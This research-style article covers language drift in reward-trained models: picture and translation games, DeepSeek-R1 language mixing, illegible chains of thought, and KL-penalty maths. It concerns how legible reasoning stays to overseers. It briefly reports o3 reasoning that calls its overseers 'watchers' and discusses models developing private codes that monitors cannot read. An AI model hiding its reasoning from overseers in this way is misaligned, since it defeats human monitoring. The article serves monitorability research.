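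## Measuring the change, with reasoning models as the main case

The reward doesn't show whether the language has changed, so developers have to test the text separately to measure drift. Structural drift (changes in grammar) and semantic drift (changes in meaning) need different tests. A message can also stay grammatical and true but convey something to the trained listener that a person wouldn't get from it, and detecting this takes a third test.

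### A game with two pictures

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, proposed a measure for each of these changes. In their game, a speaker and a listener both see two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker sends a message and the listener picks a scene. The reward is 1 for a right pick and −1 for a wrong one, however the message is worded. A listener who guesses at random is right half the time.

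Most of the speakers began as captioning models, which learn to describe pictures from captions people wrote. The researchers then trained some of these speakers on the reward, alongside a listener that was also learning.

To measure structural drift, they gave each message to a separate language model and recorded the log probability that model assigned to it. The captioning model's messages averaged −8.63, or a probability of about 1 in 5,600. After reward training without a KL penalty, the average was −442. One of these messages began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. This test scores the agents' own messages, whereas Facebook's researchers had measured how well their agents predicted human messages.

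Detecting semantic drift requires comparing the message with the facts, here the target picture. One speaker learned to use "tree" for the ground and wrote "the tent is in the tree", which is good English but wrong. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore used a second language model that takes both the target and the message as input. They also measured the share of a message's words that appear in human captions of the same picture. This share fell from 73% for the captioning model to 33% after reward training without the penalty. Garbled text also scores badly on these measures, so a low score indicates a change of meaning only if the text is still fluent.

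The third kind, which they call pragmatic drift, occurs when a person and the trained listener interpret the same message differently. They measured it as the trained listener's success rate minus people's, using 400 human picks for each speaker. The table shows results for pairs of similar pictures.

| Speaker | Fluency (log probability) | Fit to picture (log probability) | Success with trained listener | Success with people |
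|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | −8.63 | −7.72 | 77% | 78% |
| Reward training, no KL penalty | −442.00 | −279.55 | 82% | 62% |
| Reward training, KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 79% | 69% |
| Learned from scratch, no English | not given | not given | 98% | 50% |

The speaker that learned from scratch, using 100 arbitrary symbols, did best with its own listener, while people could only guess what it meant.

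Another experiment isolated pragmatic drift. The speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the speaker chose, the listener succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When training also changed how both agents processed the pictures, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person had to guess, but the trained listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence for something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture.

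Neither language model could have detected this, because nothing was wrong with the sentence. But the researchers found a cheaper substitute for testing with people. They trained another listener on human captions and froze it, and its success with a speaker predicted people's success well. For the speaker trained without a KL penalty, the frozen listener scored 63% and people scored 62%. With the penalty, the frozen listener overestimated people's success, scoring 77% against their 69%.

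### Choosing a reader

Every measure of legibility depends on the choice of reader. The probability a language model assigns to a text is easy to compute and repeatable, but it measures how predictable the text is, so a clear argument in unusual words can score worse than a false one in familiar words.

A developer can instead ask a capable model to judge the text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, wrote a prompt for rating legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A chain of thought that reads "The answer is 77" would be perfectly legible but have almost no coverage. The researchers checked the judge on chains of thought they had deliberately degraded, then applied it to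 several leading models and found high scores.

A judge gives an opinion about what a person could follow, but a strong model acting as the judge may fill in missing steps that would stop a person. A weaker model can't fill in as much. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a chain of thought and checked whether they could finish the problem, which gives a success rate instead of an opinion. Sullivan and Koller's test is similar, in that other models guess the final answer from parts of the text.

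If the text is meant for people, the most direct test is to have people judge how clear it is, but this is slow and expensive. The judges may also need expert knowledge, since a chemist and a lawyer will disagree about how clear a chemistry derivation is.

The developer can learn little about the effect of training from a single score, whichever reader they choose, because the reference model may already have written badly or the problems may be hard to discuss clearly. The developer should give the same problems to the reference model and the trained model, sample both at the same temperature, and have the same reader score the results.

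### Why chains of thought are the main case

A reasoning model writes far more than Facebook's bots did. Its text only has to lead to a correct answer, and usually no other agent has to understand it. Developers have a strong reason to care about this text, because it may reveal that a model is planning something harmful or cheating on a test.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a clear example because its developers deliberately left its reasoning unconstrained. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to format, which meant putting the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The developers skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate written solutions because they suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover.

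The model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also became hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single response. DeepSeek-AI attributes the mixing to the base model, which had learned from text in many languages, especially those two. The format reward couldn't discourage the mixing because text between the tags could satisfy it in any combination of languages.

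R1-Zero's training included a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001. DeepSeek-AI also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, over a run of 10,400 steps. After the first replacement, the penalty measured the distance from a recent copy, which might itself have drifted from the original model. A slow change in language could therefore accumulate without a large penalty at any step.

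The mixing of languages in R1-Zero's text is a change in the language, but how much harder it makes the text to read depends on the reader. Someone who knows both languages might follow it easily.

### When the model switches to English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) measures a more complete change. The researchers translated the school maths problems of GSM8K into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, then trained three small models to solve them in each language, rewarding correct answers. They call the result Cross-lingual Collapse, in which accuracy rises while the chain of thought moves to the language that dominated the model's pretraining, in practice English.

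Their measure, the target word ratio, is the share of words written in the target language's script. To compute it, a program removes the mathematical expressions, splits the rest into words, and classifies each word by its script, such as Cyrillic or Hangul. The table gives six of the fifteen combinations of model and language, tested on new GSM8K problems.

| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Target-language words before | Target-language words after |
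|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 82.9% | 0.3% |
| OLMo 2, Korean | 6.6% | 46.5% | 93.7% | 14.3% |
| Qwen, Thai | 36.6% | 68.3% | 87.2% | 8.3% |
| Llama, Thai | 58.3% | 74.6% | 94.2% | 84.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 62.0% | 69.4% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Qwen, Ukrainian | 34.8% | 39.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% |

The models either switched languages almost completely or hardly at all. In seven of the fifteen combinations of model and language, the target language fell below 15% of the words, and in the other eight it stayed above 80%. OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English, switched in all five languages. Llama switched only in Ukrainian and Qwen only in Thai, so the amount of text available in a language doesn't fully predict the outcome.

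In the Llama run in Ukrainian, the model switched to reasoning in English between about steps 100 and 250, and accuracy rose sharply over the same period. The researchers attribute the switch to exploration. The model occasionally reasons in English during training, and those attempts succeed more often because it is better at maths in English. Training therefore reinforces English, although the reward formula has no term for language.

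Qwen shifted further away from Korean when it trained on harder problems. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K alone, it wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean, compared with 14.5% when the researchers added a set of more difficult problems. On MATH500, a harder test, the model with the harder training wrote 2.1% of its words in Korean and reached 46.7% accuracy, compared with 86.5% and 27.1% for the model trained on GSM8K alone. The shift carried over to general-knowledge questions in Korean, where the Korean share was 23.4% after the harder training and 71.6% after the easier training. In the Ukrainian run, a reward for staying in the target language largely prevented the switch, but accuracy improved less.

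The researchers conclude that the models that switched to English gained by using their existing ability in English, not by learning to reason better in the target language. That fits those runs, but a model can also gain a lot without switching. Llama kept most of its reasoning in Thai and improved by 16.3 points, almost as much as it gained in Ukrainian by switching.

Counting words by script works here because none of the five languages uses the Latin alphabet. The method couldn't distinguish French from English, and nonsense in Korean would get a perfect score. It also counts technical terms in Latin letters as English, which may explain some of the English in chains that are otherwise in the target language. The models drifted from the language the designers had asked for into English, which is still a human language and made their reasoning easier for an English-speaking overseer to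 read.

### Nonsense in answers to science questions

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, looked for text that no reader could follow. He tested 14 models on questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, without the multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3, and six Claude models from Anthropic. The other four were ordinary chat models or smaller models trained to imitate R1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the legibility of each stretch of about 5,000 characters, with higher scores for less legible text.

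Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, then returned to normal language for the final answer. In one example, R1 has to count the possible products of a chemical reaction. Its reasoning starts out clear, with a score of 1, and becomes less legible as it goes on. Near the end, with a score of 8, it writes "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one" before boxing the answer 2. Illegible text was more common late in a chain of thought and on harder questions.

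Jose thought reward training was the likely cause, partly because DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote illegible text. The paper's abstract reports more illegible reasoning in larger models trained the same way, but his post reports that illegibility was mostly uncorrelated with size.

Jose then tested whether the strange text helps the model answer correctly. If a model had found a private code better than English, its illegible chains should lead to more correct answers. He took 100 samples from QwQ on each question and calculated the correlation between legibility and correctness separately for each question, because hard questions produce both more illegible text and more mistakes, which would distort a comparison across questions. The average correlation was 0.061, on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 0.4%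 of the variation in correctness.

This is evidence, at least in QwQ, against the idea that illegible text is a private code that works better than clear text, but the average combines questions where the correlation is positive with questions where it is negative. It also doesn't show that the illegible text is useless. A chain with strange words could do as well as a clear one because the strange words help the model reach the answer, or because the model ignores them, as the small models trained at high sampling temperatures apparently did.

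### A badly configured server

Much of the R1 result is now doubtful. Jose ran R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that host models, and his R1 requests went to a host called Targon. A researcher who uses the name nostalgebraist suspected that Targon had set the model up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, he reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, three times each, with a different host, Novita.

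| Measure | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. The Targon column is nostalgebraist's own calculation from Jose's data, and he couldn't reproduce the paper's figure of 29.4% for scores of 7 or more.

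Both hosts apparently stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision, so precision alone doesn't explain the difference. The accuracy figures make a fault at Targon more likely than one at Novita. On the questions where Targon's text was most illegible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. If the illegible text had been an effective private code, removing it should not have made the answers more accurate.

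In a comment on the rerun, Jose called it "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper doesn't support some of its claims. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is also much weaker evidence, because a fault in R1's server would make R1 look worse than V3 whatever effect its training had. Jose had found the final answers coherent, which remains unexplained because, in nostalgebraist's experience, a badly configured server garbles final answers as well as reasoning.

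*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from April 2026, describes similar trouble with R1. It also reports that rerunning the original code through Novita produced no garbled text. GPT-4o gave Jose's old samples nearly the same scores as before, so a change in the judge wasn't the reason. The QwQ result did reproduce, with scores as bad as Jose's or worse. Jose thinks QwQ depends less on the host, though he isn't sure.

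Evidence also comes from models that no outside company had set up. According to the same post, METR and Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, saw incomprehensible phrases such as "parted disclaim marinade" in the reasoning of OpenAI models, followed by legible answers. OpenAI doesn't give the public access to these chains of thought, so other researchers can't measure how common such phrases are or test what they do.

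A reader who has seen similar passages may also find a strange one easier to understand. Jose discusses a passage from OpenAI's o3 containing the words "provide disclaim disclaim watchers". In other suspicious chains of thought, o3 used "watchers" for the people overseeing it. Without knowing this, a judge might dismiss the passage as noise instead of flagging it for investigation.

### What the judge was scoring

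The QwQ result has a different problem, because the judge's scores depend on more than whether the reasoning makes sense. QwQ often switches to Chinese while it reasons. For the April post, another model translated a sample of these passages and judged almost all of them coherent in context. Yet GPT-4o was much more likely to give a chain a bad score if it contained at least 100 Chinese characters, and its explanations often mentioned the change of language.

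Chains that often backtracked, using words such as "wait" and "alternatively", also tended to get worse scores, although a reader can follow backtracking. Models presumably backtrack more on hard questions, so this could account for some of the illegibility that Jose found on those questions.

Other models given the same text and scoring prompt disagreed considerably with GPT-4o. A judge can therefore score consistently and still be wrong about the property the developer has in mind. Scoring nonsense, changes of language and backtracking separately would make the results easier to interpret. A developer could also ask people to read the worst-scoring examples, which is how both reruns established that R1's text wasn't garbled.

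### What happens when the illegible text is removed

Jose also tested directly whether QwQ needs its illegible text. He cut each chain of thought at the first stretch that scored 6 or more, gave the model the earlier part, and made it answer immediately. The abstract reports a 53% fall in accuracy, while the post reports a 36% increase in incorrect answers.

These figures measure different things, and both could describe the same experiment. Suppose QwQ gets 40 questions in 100 right with its full reasoning and 60 wrong. If accuracy falls by 53%, it gets about 19 right and 81 wrong. The number of wrong answers has then risen by 35%, close to the post's figure. (The calculation ignores partly correct answers, which Jose's scoring allows.)

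The experiment doesn't show that the illegible words were useful, whichever figure one uses. One commenter on the post pointed out that Jose had removed everything after the cut, including any clear reasoning. If a model writes a paragraph of nonsense and then a correct calculation, this method removes the calculation too. Jose repeated the test with stretches of 500 characters instead of 5,000 and got similar results. Shorter stretches place the cut more precisely, but the method still removes any clear text after it. A useful control would be to cut fully legible chains of thought at the same points and measure how much accuracy drops.

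Jose made the model answer immediately because, when he let it continue from the cut, it often wrote at least as much new reasoning as he had removed. But forcing an answer can itself lower performance, because the model has rarely had to answer in the middle of its reasoning. Another commenter described a model trained on loan applications that seemed not to need its chain of thought. Forcing it to answer at once still reduced its score from 99.5% to 81.3%, which he attributed to the unfamiliar situation.

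The commenters proposed a better experiment:

1. Collect chains of thought with their answers.
2. Delete only the nonsensical words and keep everything else.
3. Train the model on the edited text so that it gets used to their absence.
4. Measure its accuracy again.

One of them was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by at most 3%. Jose expected a larger fall for models whose reasoning was as strange as o3's, because even capable models have trouble telling useless words from useful ones. When he asked a Claude model to explain one passage, it replied only that it was confused. He had planned an experiment like this but hadn't run it.

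Another test in the April post measured whether giving QwQ complete chains of thought improved its answers. Less legible chains helped more, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for length. So it remains unclear whether QwQ's illegible text contributes anything.

### Whether a weaker model can use the text

Roytburg and colleagues avoid the question of what looks legible. They generated 84,396 chains of thought by giving 12 reasoning models with openly available parameters the same 7,033 problems in competition mathematics, graduate science and law-school logic. They left out models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet because the providers return only a summary of the reasoning. If the same was true of any of Jose's Claude models, the judge was scoring summaries for those models, which would naturally be legible.

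To calculate a transfer score, the researchers take a chain of thought that reached the right answer and show a weaker model the opening portion, then repeat this with longer and longer portions. Each time, the weaker model can write up to 1,024 tokens of its own before it must answer. The two weaker models are Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion).

The paper divides each chain into 50 parts, but five are enough to show the method. Suppose we test one weak model on four chains from the same reasoning model, writing 1 where the weak model gets the answer right:

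| Share of the chain shown | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The main score, first-order transfer utility, is the mean of the bottom row:

(0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1.00) / 5 = 0.65

With two weak models, the researchers calculate this for each and take the average. If all four chains were like D, the score would be only 0.20. The reasoning would not help the weak model until the end, perhaps because the chains skipped steps the model needed.

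A model could earn a perfect 1.00 by stating the answer in its first sentence. Roytburg and colleagues therefore use a second score, which measures how evenly the moments of first success are spread along the chains. In the example, a quarter of the chains first succeed at each of 20%, 40%, 60% and 100%. The score is the entropy of this distribution divided by its largest possible value:

ln 4 / ln 5 = 0.86

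If every chain gave the answer in its first sentence, all the first successes would fall in the same part and this score would be zero.

The most accurate of the 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th on the main transfer score. Its chains of thought were fairly short, with little repetition. OpenReasoning-32B, whose chains were much longer, solved 58% and ranked second on transfer. Across the study, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer was −0.39.

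That figure makes the pattern look more regular than it is. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third for transfer, while Magistral-Small, with a middling accuracy of 62%, ranked last. When we correlate the 12 models' overall accuracy and transfer ranks, we get only about −0.17. The paper's 95% interval, from −0.42 to −0.36, is far too narrow for a comparison of 12 models. The study shows that an accurate model can write reasoning that is hard for weaker models to use, but it is weak evidence that higher accuracy generally has this effect.

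Longer chains usually transferred better, with a correlation of 0.68. But the rankings stayed broadly similar when the researchers adjusted for length and when they used only the text before the correct answer first appeared. The two weak models largely agreed. These results are weaker evidence about human readers, whom the study didn't test. A person may lose patience with 5,000 tokens of reasoning that helps a small model.

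Overseers need to notice mistakes in a solution more than they need to finish the problem themselves. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether weak models could notice such mistakes. They had a larger model insert a wrong answer halfway through a chain of thought and carry it through to the conclusion, and weak models then judged whether the reasoning was correct. In mathematics, models with higher transfer scores had reasoning that was easier to check. With Phi-3-Mini as the checker, the correlation between transfer and precision (the share of flagged chains that were wrong) was 0.90 for inserted mistakes and 0.87 for mistakes the reasoning models had made themselves.

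In graduate science, the relationship disappeared after adjusting for length. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that a small model can recheck a line of algebra but can't verify a fact about chemistry that it never learned. A clear chain of thought doesn't give an overseer the knowledge needed to catch a false premise.

They also checked whether existing reward models score text higher when weaker models can use it. They tested two general reward models and one that scores mathematical reasoning step by step, using the 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved. None of the three sets of scores correlated with transfer more strongly than −0.09. A developer who added one of these reward models to training would therefore have little reason to expect more usable reasoning.

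## Adding a term for language to the reward

A designer who wants readable text usually has to train for it directly, by adding a second score to the reward:

total = task reward + weight × language score

The language score can be a likelihood, a negative KL divergence, or a count of words in the right language. A related method, used by researchers at Facebook, leaves the reward unchanged and mixes supervised updates on human text into the training.

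| Term | What it measures | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable a separate language model finds the text | Running that model on every text | Fluent text with the wrong meaning |
| KL penalty | How far the word probabilities have moved from the reference model's | Storing the reference model and running it on every text | New meanings for ordinary phrases, and faults the reference model already had |
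| Language consistency | The share of words in the chosen language | A short script that classifies words | Nonsense in the chosen language |
| Supervised updates | How well the model predicts human examples | Collecting the examples and training on them | What the model writes in situations unlike the examples |

Each of the four terms also needs a weight, which developers usually set by trial and error. If the weight is too low, the language can still change, and if it is too high, the model learns little about the task.

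### How a KL penalty settles a tie

For the KL penalty, a short proof gives the policy that training should end with. Write a(y) for the reference model's probability of a whole text y, q(y) for the trained policy's probability, and r(y) for the task reward. Training maximises

J(q) = Σ q(y) × r(y) − β × Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / a(y))

The first sum is the expected reward, the second is the KL divergence, and β is the weight of the penalty. Now define a new distribution

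p(y) = a(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β × (log p(y) − log a(y) + log Z)

If we substitute this into J, the terms in log a cancel and leave

J(q) = β log Z − β × Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of q from p, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore p, which is proportional to the reference probability times exp(reward / β). Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and credits the result to earlier work.

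To compare a private code with English, we can divide one probability by the other, which removes Z:

p(code) / p(English) = a(code) / a(English) × exp((r(code) − r(English)) / β)

If English and the code earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the policy keeps the reference model's odds. For any β above zero, if the reference model writes English 99% of the time and the code 1% of the time, the policy does too. With β at zero, every mix of the two would be equally good.

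If the code earns 0.05 more, the result depends heavily on β. At β = 0.01, the exponential is e⁵, or about 148, and the odds of using the code rise from 1 to 99 to about 148 to 99. At β = 0.05, the exponential is only e, or about 2.72. The table shows how often the best policy uses the code.

| Extra reward for the code | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 6.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 2.7% |
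| 0.10 | 99.6% | 6.9% |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | 60% |

The agent uses the code more than half the time once the code's extra reward exceeds β × ln 99, or about 4.6β. A designer who can estimate the largest advantage a code might have can use this threshold to choose β.

The same formula gives an upper limit on β. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 more in reward than a wrong one. The trained policy will solve it more than half the time only if β is below 1/4.6, or about 0.22. Any β between 0.011 and 0.22 would therefore protect English against an advantage of 0.05 and still let the model learn the task. The range shrinks as the problem gets harder. If the reference model solves it once in a million attempts, the upper limit falls to about 0.07.

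### Where the formula stops being a guide

In practice the program calculates the penalty one token at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* estimates it in the usual way, as β times the token's log probability under the trained model minus its log probability under the reference model. If the trained model assigns an odd word a probability of 0.5 and the reference model assigns it 0.001, the deduction is β × ln 500, or 0.31 at β = 0.05. Because these deductions apply to particular words, training can make the odd word rarer without discouraging the sensible words around it. A task reward such as the payment for a deal can't do this, because it usually comes at the end of the text.

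The formula also assumes that the policy can take any form, which a neural network can't. Dymetman shows that when rewards are 1 or 0 and β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the result of sampling from the reference model and throwing away the wrong answers, but a real network ends up with a different policy.

In his example, a model can give five outputs, three of them valid. One policy gives valid outputs 93% of the time, in the same proportions as the reference model. Another gives valid outputs 98% of the time, but 88% of all its outputs are the same one, which the ideal policy would give 36% of the time. With his probabilities, the second policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064. So under a weak penalty, a model that is slightly more accurate but writes in a narrow, unusual way may score higher than one that writes much like the reference model.

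Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek-AI did every 400 steps for R1-Zero, weakens the penalty further. If each stage of training reaches its best policy, every replacement multiplies the odds of the code by the same exponential again. At β = 0.05, a code that earns 0.05 more would rise from 1% to 2.7% in the first stage, then to 6.9%, 17%, 36% and 60%. Five stages at β = 0.05 end in the same place as one stage at β = 0.01. (DeepSeek-AI's algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of answers, so its own β of 0.001 can't go straight into this calculation.)

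### From French to German through English

The clearest controlled test of language terms is a translation game that runs, like the earlier example, from French through English to German. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, trained one small neural network for each step, then joined the two as speaker and listener. The speaker's reward was the log probability that the listener gave to a human German translation:

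reward = log P(human German | speaker's English)

The listener learned at the same time, by ordinary supervised training on the German.

Both networks had first learned from translated talks. In the game, they translated captions from a collection of about 30,000 pictures, each captioned in French, English and German. The researchers used the human English captions only to evaluate the speaker's messages, so nothing in the basic reward favoured English. They also chose when to stop training based only on the quality of the German translations.

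Lee and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, a standard score for machine translation that runs from 0 to 100. BLEU calculates what share of the translation's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also appear in a human translation. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the translation is too short.

For example, suppose the human translation is "the cat is asleep on the chair" and the machine writes "the dog is asleep on the table". Five of its seven words match, along with three of six pairs, two of five triples and one of four runs of four. The score is

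100 × (5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4)^¼ ≈ 43

A correct translation such as "a cat sleeps on a chair" shares no two consecutive words with the human version, so it would score 0. BLEU is more reliable over a whole test set, where chance differences in wording partly average out, but it measures shared wording directly and meaning only indirectly.

The researchers tested two additions to the reward. One was a likelihood term, the log probability of the whole English message under a language model trained on Wikipedia text. The other was a grounding term. A separate network, trained to match pictures with captions, scored how well the English message picked out the right picture. The full reward was

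reward = log P(German | English) + β₁ × log P(English) + β₂ × log P(picture | English)

The table gives BLEU scores, which are averages over three runs wherever the speaker was learning.

| Training | English messages | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, task reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
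| Both, with likelihood | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with likelihood and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the task reward alone, the German score rose by 8.21 points while the English score fell by 14.80. Training only the listener produced most of the German gain, 6.07 points, and left the English score unchanged. Training the speaker as well added only 2.14 points to the German score and cut the English score by more than half.

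The likelihood term restored most of the English, and adding the pictures restored a little more. Grounding alone did little for BLEU, because the speaker could satisfy the grounding term with the right nouns in broken English. Adding grounding to likelihood gained 2.02 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.25 and 1.91). Lee and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but they tested it on sentences from one run of each kind. Grounding also helped with three other language models, by 1.1 to 1.2 points each time, which is further evidence for it.

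In this experiment, adding the language terms in the table raised the German score by 1.72 to 3.36 points over the task reward alone. An extra term can't raise the highest task reward a speaker could reach, so the speaker trained on the task reward alone had probably failed to find the best messages. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra terms narrowed the search. A vocabulary of about 20,000 tokens allows about 10⁴³ ten-token messages, and hardly any of them are English.

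Some features of the experiment could have made the drift worse. The speaker's training included a bonus for randomness, which can introduce odd words. The speaker also had no reason to end a message and kept repeating the same token until the researchers capped each message at the length of the French sentence. The networks were tiny by current standards, so the size of the drift is a poor guide to how much a large language model would drift.

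### Fluent English with the wrong meaning

One of the drifted speakers used "punk" to mean "child". It wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken" for a French caption about a child sitting on a rock, and the listener produced a perfect German sentence about a child on a rock. The speaker used "punk" for 15 of the 35 captions whose human English version contained "child". The word never stood for a child in the training data, so the pair must have developed this meaning during the game, which the task reward permits.

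A likelihood term does little to prevent such a swap, because "a punk is sitting on a rock" is good English. Lee and colleagues still saw some swapped words with the likelihood term, though fewer, and saw none after adding grounding. A picture-matching network that has learned what "punk" usually means would give a low score to a sentence that used the word for a child.

The likelihood term can also make a message vaguer. One French caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. With the likelihood term, the speaker wrote that a man was "in a jacket", and the German translation also omitted the colour. With grounding added, both the speaker's message and the German translation mentioned the black jacket.

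Lee and colleagues counted how often the speaker used the same word as the human translation, for each part of speech:

| Part of speech | Task reward | With likelihood | With likelihood and grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

The likelihood term restored the small grammatical words, which make text look like English. It barely improved nouns and verbs, and it made adjectives worse. Grounding improved all three of these kinds of words, which carry most of the meaning.

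The language model also assigned slightly higher probability to the English of the speaker trained with only the likelihood term than to that of the speaker trained with both terms, although the first speaker's English was further from the human translations. A developer who used the same language model to monitor drift would have picked the less accurate speaker.

### Why the reference model should see the input

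The language model in Lee and colleagues' likelihood term read the English message without the French sentence behind it. A KL penalty can do better if the reference model sees the same input as the speaker. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) writes the formula for the best policy in this form, with every probability depending on the prompt:

p(text | prompt) ∝ a(text | prompt) × exp(r(prompt, text) / β)

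Suppose the French sentence is about a cat. After "the", a general language model might give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.01 each, so a likelihood term would treat them alike. A French-to-English reference model might give "cat" 0.95 and "dog" 0.001. A speaker that always wrote "dog" would lose β × ln(1/0.001), or 6.9β, while one that always wrote "cat" would lose 0.05β. The penalty therefore helps preserve meaning as well as fluency, and it doesn't require pictures. Lee and colleagues didn't test this version.

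The two terms also differ in how they treat variety. With a minus sign in front, the KL divergence splits into two parts:

−KL = expected log probability under the reference model + entropy of the policy

A likelihood term contains only the first part, which is highest when the policy always writes the text that is most probable under the reference model. The second part, entropy, rewards the policy for spreading probability over many outputs. With both parts, the penalty is smallest when the policy matches the reference model, including how often it uses rare words.

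Lee and colleagues added entropy as a separate term with its own weight, but their likelihood term still made the language more uniform. The speaker used 2,867 different tokens on the picture captions before joint training and 2,438 after it, compared with 3,046 in the human captions. It also produced far too many quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models are trained on but rare in picture captions.

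The English score also depended on which text the language model was trained on. Training it on picture captions raised the score to about 25, compared with 21.63 for Wikipedia. Combining all the text gave 23.60, so the kind of text mattered more than the amount. A KL penalty is similarly limited by its reference model. If that model often mistranslates a word, repeating the mistake incurs little penalty.

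### Penalty or practice in the picture game

Lazaridou and colleagues compared a KL penalty with supervised updates in their game with two pictures. Their reference model was the captioning model, which sees the target picture, so the penalty covered meaning as well as fluency. In the other method, the speaker practised captioning throughout its reward training, and the procedure minimised

total loss = reward loss + λ × captioning loss

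with λ set to 0.1 or 1. The table covers pairs of similar pictures. The last column is the share of three-word runs in the messages that also appear in human captions of the same picture.

| Training | Success with trained listener | Success with people | Three-word runs shared with human captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | 77% | 78% | 30% |
| Reward only | 82% | 62% | 0% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | 22% |
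| Reward with captioning, λ = 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 18% |
| Reward with captioning, λ = 1 | 90% | 69% | 18% |

Both methods greatly reduced the damage to the language. For the picture that the reward-only speaker described with "camping camping", the speaker with the KL penalty wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but wrong. The speaker with lighter captioning practice wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent", and the one with heavier practice correctly wrote that Mike was sitting on the ground.

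But with people as listeners, none of these speakers did as well as the plain captioning model, which wasn't given the picture it had to rule out. There was plenty of room for improvement, since people picked the right picture 97% of the time when another person had chosen captions that distinguished the two.

The trained listener did much better with captioning practice than with the KL penalty, perhaps because the practice made learning easier in a vocabulary of 2,685 words. People benefited very little from the practice. With λ at 0.1, the trained listener scored 23 points higher than people, compared with 20 points higher without a language term and 10 points higher with the KL penalty. Supervised practice can therefore keep the text close to English while the speaker and listener develop their own interpretation of it.

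Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 made the messages more fluent, with the average log probability rising from −18.08 to −10.68. Success with people didn't improve, and the share of single words found in human captions fell from 78% to 63%. With 400 human picks per speaker, differences of two points could be due to chance. The researchers tested the captioning model and the reward-trained speakers with people in separate sessions, so that comparison is less exact.

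### Counting words in the right language

After R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency reward to the training of R1, its successor. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward is

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The company added this number directly to the other rewards. It takes almost no compute, because no second model has to process the text.

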